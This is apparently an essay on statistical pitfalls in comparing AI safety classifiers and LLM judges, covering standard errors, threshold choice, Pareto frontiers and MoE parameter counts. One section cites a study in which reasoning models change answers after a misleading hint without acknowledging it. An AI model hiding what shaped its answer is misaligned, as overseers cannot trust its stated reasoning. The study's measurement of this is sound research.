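Each plotted percentage is an estimate from a finite number of items. If an evaluator catches a share p of n independent items, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 problems, on which a model that solves half of them has a standard error of 4 percentage points. With 1,479 harmful requests, Shieldstral's 40.4% has a standard error of 1.3 points. Its true rate could easily be anywhere from 38% to 43%.

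Comparing two evaluators requires the standard error of the difference between their scores. If Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b at low effort had seen different requests, this standard error would be 1.8 points. They saw the same requests, which usually makes the comparison more precise, because an unusually hard set of requests lowers both scores. When the difference is small, its standard error is about √(d/n), where n is the number of requests and d is the share of them that exactly one of the two evaluators catches. If d were 20%, the standard error would be 1.2 points.

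The 0.2-point difference is not convincing for any value of d. Even if the two evaluators disagreed on just three requests, all in favour of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a split at least that lopsided would arise by chance a quarter of the time. Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b at low effort are tied in detection, although the difference in their compute is much more certain. The plot therefore gives no good reason to place only one of them on the frontier.

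The larger gaps are less likely to be due to sampling noise. Iris leads Qwen3.8-27B at low effort by 8.0 points (standard error 1.6), and Qwen3.8-27B at low effort leads gpt-oss-safeguard-20b at high effort by 4.5 points (standard error 1.7). Both standard errors treat the samples as independent.

These standard errors are probably too small. Ovalle and colleagues score each turn in a longer conversation as a separate item, and an evaluator that misses one harmful turn is more likely to miss the next. If every conversation had three requests, and successes within it had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would be 1.4 times as large. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, notes that standard errors that account for related items can be more than three times the usual ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites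 a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small, so correcting them means multiplying by 1.7 to 2.5. With a multiplier of 2.5, Iris's lead would still be about two standard errors, but Qwen3.8-27B's lead over gpt-oss-safeguard-20b would be only about one.

#### Error from the threshold

Detection at a fixed false-positive rate has a second source of error, because the safe requests determine the threshold. With 1,716 safe requests, the 5% limit allows 85 flags. An evaluator that flags 5% of this sample might flag 4% or 6% of another, since the standard error is about half a percentage point.

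That half-point matters much more for some models than for others. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at its highest effort catches 46.6% of harmful requests when the false-positive limit is 5% and 87.3% when it is 10%, a gain of about 8 points of detection for each point of false positives. If the slope is similar near the 5% limit, uncertainty about the threshold adds about 4 points to the model's standard error, three times as much as the sampling of harmful requests. Iris gains only 10 points over the same range, so the same uncertainty adds about 1 point. An error bar calculated from the harmful requests alone would be about the same length for both models.

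#### Reading error bars

Readers often check whether two error bars overlap, and this is easy to get wrong. *PoQ-Judge* gives DeBERTa's correlation an interval of 0.663 to 0.816 and describes it as clear of the best rival's interval, 0.578 to 0.711, but the two overlap between 0.663 and 0.711. This overlap doesn't prove that the evaluators are equally good, because neither bar accounts for both evaluators having scored the same items. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* argues that a single error bar per model can't, in general, support every comparison on a list. When two points are close, authors should report the difference between them with its own interval.

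Uncertainty can also be estimated for the frontier itself. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026), which studies when to cut a model's reasoning short, repeatedly resamples its questions and reasoning traces and reports uncertainty around each frontier. For the Iris comparison, a similar procedure would draw whole conversations at random with replacement, reset every threshold, and record which evaluators are on the frontier in each draw. With Iris left out, Shieldstral would probably be on the compute frontier in a little under half of the draws, and reporting that share is more informative than a "no" in a table.

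The usual formulas for confidence intervals become unreliable with only a hundred or so labelled items. In *Skewed Score*, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute warn that standard intervals often understate the uncertainty in small samples. They propose fitting a statistical model to the scores that human and automatic graders give, with terms for the grader, the item and features such as response length. Simulating new scores from the fitted model produces a range of plausible agreement figures. The fitted terms also help show whether disagreement comes from random noise or from a consistent bias, such as a judge that is always stricter than the human.

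### The same plot for responses

For responses, Iris again leads on both axes, catching 93.2% of 1,040 harmful responses at the 5% limit. With Iris excluded, Shieldstral has the fewest active parameters and the highest detection rate, 65.7%, so it is the only point on the frontier by active parameters. The frontier by compute also includes gpt-oss-safeguard-20b at low effort, which uses the least compute but catches only 26.1%, so a reader would choose Shieldstral from either plot.

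Even here, the frontier depends on which score is plotted for Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard labels some content "controversial", and its plotted score of 65.6% averages the results of a strict mode, which counts that label as harmful, and a loose mode, which doesn't. The strict mode alone catches 66.3%, or seven more responses than Shieldstral, and would be on both frontiers. The standard error is about 1.5 points, though, so the strict mode and Shieldstral are again tied.

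### Trend lines across dense and mixture-of-experts models

Some plots include a straight line through all the points to show how agreement rises with compute. That line can be badly misleading if the horizontal axis shows active parameters and the plot includes both dense and MoE models. The active count measures arithmetic, but what a model can do also depends on its total parameter count.

In a hypothetical plot, one dense judge has 4 billion parameters and 60% agreement, and another has 40 billion and 70%. The line through them rises 10 points for a tenfold increase in size. If an MoE judge with 4 billion active parameters, 100 billion in total and 70% agreement is added, the best-fitting line rises only 5 points. Its R², the share of the variation in agreement that the line accounts for, falls from 1 to 0.25. The relationship between size and agreement is unchanged for the dense judges.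 The line is flatter because the MoE judge is plotted at 4 billion parameters even though it has 100 billion in total.

Equally capable models can have very different active parameter counts. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) cites an MoE model with 0.85 billion active parameters and 17.5 billion in total that matches a dense model with 6.1 billion. A plot of active parameters would place the two models a factor of seven apart. This would correctly show the difference in compute, but a line through the two points would suggest that size has no effect on agreement.

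The most direct evidence comes from *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (Liew, Shinzato and Dong, 2026), which compares MoE models of many shapes, with 30 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on the same amount of text. Total parameters alone explained more of the variation in the models' error when predicting new text (R² of 0.926) than active parameters alone did (0.641). Combining the active count with the sparsity factor raised the R² to 0.944.

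Their fitted formula gives a sense of the size of the effect. Prediction error is proportional to

N_total^(−0.052) × E^(0.023) × k^(−0.018)

where E is the number of experts and k is the number each token uses. Suppose a designer gives a model eight times as many experts and leaves everything else alone. The active count doesn't change, and if the attention weights are small, the total rises about eightfold. By the formula, prediction error falls by about 6%. To get the same improvement with the original number of experts, the designer would need to roughly triple the model's size, and its active count would triple too.

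The models were small, and prediction error is a different measure from agreement. Still, if active parameter count is an incomplete guide to ability even among MoE models with similar designs and training, a line fitted to a mix of dense and MoE models from different developers is likely to be a worse guide.

#### A line with an R² of 0.07

Young (2026) drew such a line for 12 open reasoning models in *Lie to Me*. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it. Where the hint changed a model's answer, Claude Sonnet 4 checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint. Young's measure of faithfulness, the share of these cases in which it did, ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The plot has the same structure as one of compute against agreement, but the models were answering questions,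 not acting as evaluators, so the results have no direct bearing on how agreement varies with size.

A linear fit of faithfulness against the logarithm of active parameters had an R² of 0.07, and Young concluded that scale had no strong linear relationship with faithfulness. One of the 12 models has an undisclosed parameter count. Recalculating from the paper's tables with the other 11 gives the same R².

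Replacing active with total parameters for those 11 models raises the R² to about 0.55. The six MoE models average 77% faithfulness and the five dense models 65%, although many of the MoE models have few active parameters. When the two groups are fitted separately, faithfulness rises by about 11 points for MoE models and 17 points for dense models with each tenfold increase in active parameters. A single line through all 11 models rises by only 8 points.

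These results don't prove that total size causes faithfulness. Each slope is based on five or six models, and the largest models also differ in age, developer and training. Young attributes most of the variation to training and model family, and two dense models with 32 billion parameters do differ by 25 points. But the flat line is weak evidence that size doesn't matter, because the horizontal axis showed only part of each model's size.

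Authors can fit separate trend lines to dense and MoE models, or mark each point with its total parameter count. Fitting a line within one family of dense models avoids the problem.

### Missing evaluators

A frontier depends on which evaluators are in the plot. Leaving Iris out of the request comparison increased the number of points on the frontier from one to three or four.

Closed models are the most common omission from these plots because their active parameter counts aren't public. GPT-5, for example, couldn't be plotted beside How2Judge, the smaller judge trained to imitate it. Guessing a parameter count would be worse than leaving the model out. One remedy is to draw a horizontal line at the closed model's agreement, since the line shows how accurate a judge can be and doesn't require a parameter count.

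The alternative is to plot agreement against price, which also reflects the provider's margin and discounts. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, plotted Cohen's kappa against the projected bill for six OpenAI models to choose a judge of German medical answers. They picked GPT-5-mini, which had about the same kappa as much more expensive models. This was a reasonable way to save money, but their measure of agreement is weak. They had no expert labels, so they used GPT-5.4, one of the six candidates, as the reference, and the kappas therefore measure how closely each judge agrees with GPT-5.4. The kappas also come from only 100 pairs of answers. If a judge matched the reference on 80 of them and chance agreement were 40%, its kappa would be 0.67 with a standard error of about 0.07, which is too large to separate judges with similar kappas.

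Baselines can also be poorly matched. In the Iris comparison, only Iris learned the test policy from labelled examples. Six of the other seven models received the policy in a prompt, and Qwen3Guard applied its own built-in policy. A small dense classifier trained on Iris's data would have shown how much of Iris's lead comes from its training data and how much from its design.

Results on the public benchmarks depend partly on the policy behind the labels. With the original labels, Shieldstral has a higher mean F1 than Iris on both requests (81.9% against 81.6%) and responses (85.3% against 82.0%). Ovalle and colleagues then removed the 16% of items whose labels both DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash judged to conflict with Iris's policy. On the remaining items, Iris led Shieldstral by 6.7 points on requests and 2.9 on responses. The filtered results are the relevant ones for a team that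 wants to enforce Iris's policy, but Iris isn't clearly better for a team with a different policy.

### Thresholds and settings chosen on the test items

Tuning an evaluator on the items used to test it makes it look better than it is. Ovalle and colleagues set each model's 5% threshold on the test items, then checked the effect by choosing thresholds on part of the data and applying them to the rest, without splitting any conversation between the two. Over 20 random splits, no model's detection rate changed by more than 1.2 points, and Iris always stayed ahead. Setting thresholds on the test items therefore doesn't explain Iris's lead, but a 1.2-point change is six times the margin that kept Shieldstral off the compute frontier.

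Picking each model's best setting from the test results has a similar effect. If two settings were equally good and each had an independent standard error of 1.2 points, the higher-scoring one would appear about 0.7 points too good on average. This exaggeration grows with the number of settings. Salinas and colleagues began their search with 4,480 judges and 400 human-labelled comparisons. If every judge truly agreed with humans 45% of the time and their errors were independent, the highest-scoring one would appear to agree about 54% of the time. Real judges make many of the same errors, so the exaggeration would be smaller, but a frontier drawn through the highest scores would still partly reflect luck.

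Salinas and colleagues avoided this by choosing their final judges on one set of comparisons and reporting agreement on 3,000 others, with a standard error of about 1 point. The tuned large judge beat the medium one by 2 points on those 3,000, but on a separate test set the medium judge led, 78% to 76%. A frontier from one test set may not hold on another, even when the judges were selected properly.

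### What the caption should report

A reader can check most of these problems if the caption, or a table beside the plot, gives:

- the cost measure, with the rule for counting active parameters and the total count for each MoE model;
- the tokens read and written per judgment, the number of samples, and any assumption about reused prompts;
- the setting behind each point, including reasoning effort and threshold, and the data used to choose it;
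- the agreement statistic, the source of the reference labels, and the number of items, with harmful and safe items counted separately for a detection rate;
- what the error bars cover, and the interval for the difference between any two points that the text ranks;
- which evaluators are missing, and why.
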